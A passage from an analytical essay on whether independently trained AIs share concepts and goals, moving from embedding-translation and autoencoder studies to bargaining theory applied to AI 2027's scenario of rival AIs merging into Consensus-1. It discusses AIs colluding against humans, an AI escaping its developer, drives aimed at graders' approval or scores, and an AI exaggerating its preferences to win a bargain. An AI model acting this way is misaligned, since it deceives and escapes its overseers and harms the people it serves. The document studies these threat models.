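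Each translator trained on a million short passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. It learns to convert both models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, into a shared format and back. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network misclassifies. The translator must also preserve how similar passages are to each other, and an embedding translated to the other model's format and back must come out nearly unchanged. De Blanc's procedure similarly used maps in both directions.

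The researchers tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the correct list than to any of about 8,000 others. This table gives the success rate for four pairs of models. The no-translation column uses the same questions and encyclopedia answers as the next column.

| From and to | No translation | Questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
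| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Getting 99% right with no dictionary would be impossible unless the two models had arranged their texts in very similar ways. But GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, and they were so alike from the start that they needed no translator. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best attempt. The translators learned only from questions and encyclopedia text, and some did very badly on medical records. The correct record ranked about 1,400th on average in translations from GTR to E5. An AI that has just changed its ontology is also in an unfamiliar situation, so a translation that worked on everyday subjects might fail.

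### Two readings of one network

Sparse autoencoders, tools for finding readable features in a network, seem to give a much less encouraging result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, they looked for about 131,000 features in part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and only 30% of the features were the same across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and two datasets, though some autoencoder designs were more consistent than others.

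The experiment involved only one AI at a time, so it isn't evidence that two AIs have different concepts. Llama's weights stayed the same, and the autoencoder's starting point changed. Two geographers might similarly divide one mountain range into different regions without disagreeing about the height of any peak. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the concepts it uses.

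The result does make it harder to find out whether two AIs share a concept. If researchers ran one autoencoder on Agent-4 and another on DeepCent-2, and most of the features didn't match, the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. The researchers would first need to know how well the features matched when both autoencoders were run on Agent-4. The same problem affects any attempt to identify the concept a drive is attached to, because one autoencoder might produce a single feature for "approval" where another produced several overlapping ones.

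### Whether models' preferences become more alike

Two models could arrange their concepts in exactly the same way and want different things, so it would be better to measure preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and tested whether a single utility function could explain the choices. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, they used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and some random variation *σ*. The probability that a model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

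*P*(1 over 2) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. If outcome 1 is better by one unit on average and each *σ*² is 0.5, the model should choose it about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. This makes each model more consistent with itself, but two consistent models can still have different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, which is more direct evidence for shared goals than any comparison of representations.

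Critics object that these preferences are unstable, because a model may choose differently when someone rewords the question. If rewording changes two models' answers in the same way, some of their similarity may come from how they respond to wording. The models also learned from similar text and were trained in similar ways to answer politely. This could make their answers alike, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence about drives learned from training on long tasks.

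The choice of questions also matters. Two models whose drives were about different things could agree on thousands of questions if no question covered a case where those things differ, such as working code that the reviewer hates.

### From shared concepts to shared goals

Even if two separately trained AIs had exactly the same concepts, they could still want different futures, as A and B did when one chose trivial tasks and the other chose approving creatures. Similarly, two chess players agree about every piece on the board, but each wants to win. In Wentworth and Lorell's notation, if *Λ* is a concept that Alice and Bob share, Alice's goal could be any function *U*ᴬ(*Λ*) and Bob's any function *U*ᴮ(*Λ*). The theorem doesn't cover goals, so it doesn't imply any relation between the two functions.

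Commenting on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less certain whether human values themselves are.

The argument from shared concepts to shared goals also requires that, when a drive fits several concepts equally well, AIs with those concepts attach it to the same one. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) defends a similar claim. He argues that what we refer to depends partly on us and partly on which things in the world are good candidates for reference. The best candidates have *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne explain in *Naturalness* that, on Lewis's view, the property of being negatively charged is much more natural than the property of being either negatively charged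 or part of a spoon.

One of Lewis's own examples is a cat called Bruce. A cat-shaped region of air and dust always follows a few steps behind Bruce, but it is a far worse candidate for the name because nothing changes at its edges. Lewis also discusses Saul Kripke's puzzle about a person doing sums. Everything this person has ever done fits addition, but it also fits "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers and gives the answer 5 whenever a number is too large. Lewis thinks the person means addition by default, because quaddition needs an extra "or". He applies the same rule to desires, so he takes someone who wants a long life to want just that, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday.

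This would rule out many strange ways to re-ground a drive. Training that is consistent with an AI wanting approval is also consistent with it wanting approval until 2030 and puddles afterwards, and Lewis gives us a reason to reject the second interpretation. It would also help Armstrong's robot discard contrived extensions of its goal.

It is much less helpful for choosing between approval, the score and correct results, since none of them is contrived in that way. One could argue that the score is the most natural, because a high number in a file is the same sort of thing in every task, while a correct result is a working invoice in one task and a valid proof in another. One could also argue that correct results are more natural, because they affect customers and mathematicians long after the file is gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some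 philosophers think the distinction between natural and unnatural properties is only a projection of human interests. If they are right, two AIs with different interests might not agree on which concepts are natural.

Lewis's rule is also for interpreting a mind, not for predicting what it will do next. He insists that it isn't a psychological fact that people tend to have natural desires. Someone who has always meant addition could decide tomorrow to start quadding. Likewise, two AIs could both have had drives for correct results, by Lewis's standard, and still settle on different things after reflection.

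Ngo's account of value systematization predicts a psychological pressure towards simpler values, but it doesn't require all AIs to end up with the same ones. If two AIs simplify their drives and measure simplicity using the same concepts, they may well simplify them in similar ways. To arrive at the same goal, they would also need similar starting drives and a similar willingness to give them up, and there would have to be only one simplest answer.

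Which concepts count as natural can also change after training. In the discussion with commenters, Wentworth accepted that whether a concept is natural depends on the surroundings. If only one tree were left in the universe, most of its genetic sequence would carry no information about anything far away, so it would stop being a natural abstraction. He also agreed that an unnatural concept can become natural if powerful enough agents use it. An AI that cared about grading could fill the world with graders. Any other AI would then need a good concept of grading to predict that world, but it wouldn't have to care about grading.

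## What unsettled drives mean for a merger of two AIs

The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* might share nearly all their concepts and still want different futures. They agree to merge anyway, and at least one of them does so on behalf of a predecessor that had not worked out what its drives were for.

### The terms of the deal

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree in 2028 to support each other's interests against the humans, and in 2029 they propose a joint successor, Consensus-1. The AIs of both nations design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, so each can check the other's work. *AI 2027* assumes that this is easy for AIs that already know how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, and that they can train it to follow a treaty much as a company would train it to follow a specification.

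Both countries then replace their old AIs in stages while each side monitors the other. The deal doesn't depend on trust or goodwill, because an AI that backed out when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Either AI could hide a datacentre, but Consensus-1 would hunt for it.

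Monitoring of this kind can confirm that both sides have installed the successor they agreed on, but not that they meant the same thing by the treaty. An AI might also agree to the treaty in good faith, then finish working out its goals halfway through the replacement and realise that the treaty misdescribed them. If it backed out, it would face the same war as an AI that had cheated.

In note 29 to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Consensus-1 serves its parents, Agent-5 and its DeepCent equivalent, and that Agent-5 serves Agent-4. Note 33 extends this chain to Agent-4's own tangle of drives. The notes give less detail about the Chinese side, but they mention counterparts of Agent-4 there, so that side may have a similar chain.

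Note 29 compares Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can shape all later generations however they please. Agent-4 has that power, but the story doesn't specify whether, by 2029, it has decided what it wants.

### Adding two utility functions

In the standard model of a merger, the successor maximises a weighted sum of its parents' utility functions:

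*U*ᶜ(*x*) = *k*ᴬ*U*ᴬ(*x*) + *k*ᴮ*U*ᴮ(*x*)

Here *x* is an outcome, and the bargaining weights *k*ᴬ and *k*ᴮ measure how much each parent counts. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known argument for this form in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state his theorem for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Suppose that both parents and the successor rank lotteries by expected utility, and that whenever both parents think one lottery is at least as good as another, the successor agrees. Then the successor maximises a weighted sum of the parents' utilities, with no negative weights.

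The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also requires a single set of outcomes that both parents can evaluate. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out that Harsanyi's model presupposes that everyone faces the same lotteries. Two AIs with different ontologies would first have to translate their goals into a common ontology. An unsettled drive causes trouble even after that. If one AI hasn't decided whether creatures that never disapprove count as evaluators, it has no definite utility for a world full of them, so the weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities has no definite value for that world either.

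### The compromise in the three-futures example

The invented AIs A and B have settled their drives, so the model applies to them. A cares most about passed checks and B cares most about approval. With equal bargaining weights, the sums are:

| Future | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real research | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2. Trivial tasks with automatic checks | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
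| 3. Creatures that approve of everything | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The compromise is real research, which is neither AI's first choice. Research wins whenever A has between about 34% and 91% of the total weight, so the weights don't have to be exactly equal. Both AIs also do better with research than with a coin toss between their favourites, which would be worth 0.46 to A and 0.435 to B on average.

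Now suppose that the AIs agree on a goal in words instead of numbers. Both have a drive to succeed at tasks, so they agree to build a successor that maximises "success", and both could have approved the design after reading every line of it. If the successor interprets the word as A does, it chooses the trivial tasks, and B gets 0.22 instead of the 0.45 it would have had from the compromise. If it interprets the word as B does, it chooses the approving creatures, and A gets 0.25 instead of 0.65.

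Stating the numbers lets an AI gain by exaggerating. Suppose B claims to care only about approval. Its stated values for the three futures become 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0, and the sums become 0.85, 0.77 and 1.25. The successor then chooses the creatures, which are really worth 0.65 to B. A couldn't disprove the claim from B's behaviour in training, because that behaviour fits any set of weights. A might catch the lie by examining B's network, but if B's drive were still unsettled, there might be no definite fact for A to find.

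### When the two AIs expect different things

Harsanyi's model gives everyone the same probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a machine should serve two players who disagree about what will happen. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

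If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot cannot carry it out if it maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights after seeing the cake.

Critch proves that a plan is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan is better for one player without being worse for the other, only if the robot chooses its actions to maximise

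*k*ᴬ*P*ᴬ(*o*) Eᴬ[*U*ᴬ] + *k*ᴮ*P*ᴮ(*o*) Eᴮ[*U*ᴮ]

for some starting weights. *P*ᴬ(*o*) is the probability that Alice gave in advance to what the robot has observed, given its actions, and Eᴬ[*U*ᴬ] is her expected utility by her own beliefs. The second term does the same for Bob. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

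Under such a deal, Consensus-1 would gradually favour whichever parent had predicted the world better. That could matter a great deal to DeepCent-2, which is far less capable than Agent-5. But Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two superintelligences that shared their evidence might have few disagreements left to bet on.

Critch's model requires less agreement about ontology than Harsanyi's. The players must agree on what the robot can do and observe and on how many steps it will take, but each can describe the world with a separate set of states. Critch combines these into one larger set by labeling each state with the player it belongs to. DeepCent-2 therefore would not have to translate its goal into Agent-5's ontology, but it would still need a definite utility for every history of its own states, which an AI in an ontological crisis doesn't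 have. In this model, evidence changes the bargaining weights but not the utility functions.

### Bargaining with several candidate goals

One way to model an unsettled drive is as a set of utility functions, one for each way the AI might interpret the drive. The AI prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks them that way, and otherwise it leaves the two unranked. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to parties with preferences of this kind. If the successor respects every preference that the parties share, each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum of one utility function from each party's set.

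This permits the successor to have more settled preferences than its parents. Using the numbers in the table, suppose A and B have not yet reflected, and each is still torn between valuing checks most and valuing approval most. The successor could adopt the first interpretation for both parents and build the trivial tasks. It would not violate any preference they shared, since neither had a settled view of the three futures. Danan and colleagues note that the choice of candidates is not unique, so the theorem lets the successor choose them.

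Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a rule that removes this freedom. If no party thinks that one lottery is at least as good as another, the successor must not think so either. They prove that the successor must then keep a weighted sum for every combination of the parties' candidates, if there are two outcomes that every candidate ranks the same way. A and B meet this condition, since a complete success ranks above a complete failure under both interpretations.

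A successor that followed both rules would inherit its parents' indecision along with their goals. In the example, it couldn't rank any of the three futures against another, because the two interpretations give conflicting rankings for every pair. That would protect A and B from a premature choice, but somebody would eventually have to choose. The model also assumes that each AI can list its candidate interpretations. An AI choosing between approval and the recorded score may be able to, but one wondering what would count as a task after all the graders have gone may not.

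### Three ways to arrange a merger

A and B could interpret their drives first and then bargain. They could merge first and let the successor interpret the drives. Or they could divide the world's resources and each interpret its own drive at its own pace. This table compares the results, assuming that if they divide the resources, A fills its half with trivial tasks, B fills its half with approving creatures, and each cares equally about both halves.

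| Arrangement | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret first, then bargain with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Merge first; the successor interprets "success" as A does | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Merge first; the successor interprets "success" as B does | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Divide resources equally | 0.46 | 0.435 |

Interpreting their drives first gives the two AIs the best combined result, but it takes time. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027, and China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, which the Americans refuse. If the gap in ability were growing, the weaker AI would have less to offer after each month of reflection, and might reasonably prefer a vague treaty now to a precise one later. Reflection could also make the AIs harder to reconcile. Before reflecting, if each thought it was equally likely to end up with either set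 of values, both would value the three futures at 0.55, 0.445 and 0.45 and choose research. After reflecting, A prefers the trivial tasks and B prefers the creatures.

They could therefore benefit from committing to research before they know which interpretation they will reach, since this would insure each against the other's favourite. Keeping the promise afterwards would be difficult, especially for B, which would give up 0.20 relative to its first choice. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, raise the same worry about contracts that contain hidden bets, which work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. The staged replacement in *AI 2027* largely solves this problem, because by the end neither parent has the power to withdraw.

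Merging first is quick, but one parent may lose most of what it wanted. The parents could reduce that danger with a more careful treaty. It could require the successor to preserve both parents, let each reflect separately, and add up their conclusions with weights fixed in advance, rather than to maximise success. If this worked, A and B would get the same 0.65 and 0.45 as if they had reflected first. Each would have to trust the successor to run the reflection fairly, as Agent-4 trusts Agent-5.

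Dividing resources gives each AI the same value, on average, as an even gamble on how the successor will interpret "success", without the risk that one AI's interpretation will govern everything. But then nobody does the research, which both AIs would have preferred to the division.

### Whether splitting resources avoids the problem

One could object that none of this matters much, because AIs can divide energy, matter and computing power without knowing their final values. These resources are useful for almost any goal. Similarly, shareholders in a company merger can agree on who gets 40% of the new company without agreeing on what to spend the money on.

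*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, ends with a deal of this type. Agent-4 has escaped from OpenBrain and allied with Deep-2, the Chinese AI. The two negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI loyal to its developers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 agree to leave Earth alone. Deep-2 gets half the rest of the universe, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each, with Elara-3 holding its quarter for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, a much stronger backer than any country that hosts Agent-4.

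This scenario also has a Consensus-1, but it enforces a public arms-control treaty and the AIs' secret division of space, and doesn't have to combine their goals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 eventually leave to pursue their own projects, which can stay vague in the scenario because the deal doesn't depend on them.

The AIs still need a way to enforce the bargain. Early on, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can seize power alone. Later, the parties rely on mass surveillance and datacentre shutdowns until Consensus-1 is ready. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* follows a version where the deal holds, partly because that was easier to model, but treats a collapse of the deal followed by world war as another plausible ending. Kokotajlo found the scenario's events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in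 his team's simulation exercises.

The objection is stronger if the AIs can trade after the split. Once they had settled their drives, they could compare A's 0.46 and B's 0.435 with what a joint plan would give them. Research everywhere would raise B's value by only 0.015, so B might hold out for more. If they gave a fifth of the world to approving creatures and the rest to research, A would get 0.57 and B 0.49. The initial split would be their fallback if the talks failed. Critch lists such fallbacks among the things his theorem leaves out, since a plan that serves one player and ignores the other can also be Pareto optimal.

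But a split protects an AI only if its goals concern its own share. An AI might conclude that fake success is bad wherever it happens, and then it would object to every trivial task in the other half. In the worst case, each AI would fill its half with something the other wanted not to exist anywhere. They might have agreed to rule this out if they had foreseen it, but a treaty signed before they work out what they want can't list objections that neither has formed yet.

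Resources are also less interchangeable than the objection assumes. Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up Earth for most of space, which is a good trade if they want room for laboratories. But if Agent-4 later decided that its drive to impress evaluators was about the approval of real people, nearly all of those people would be living on Earth, which it had given up.
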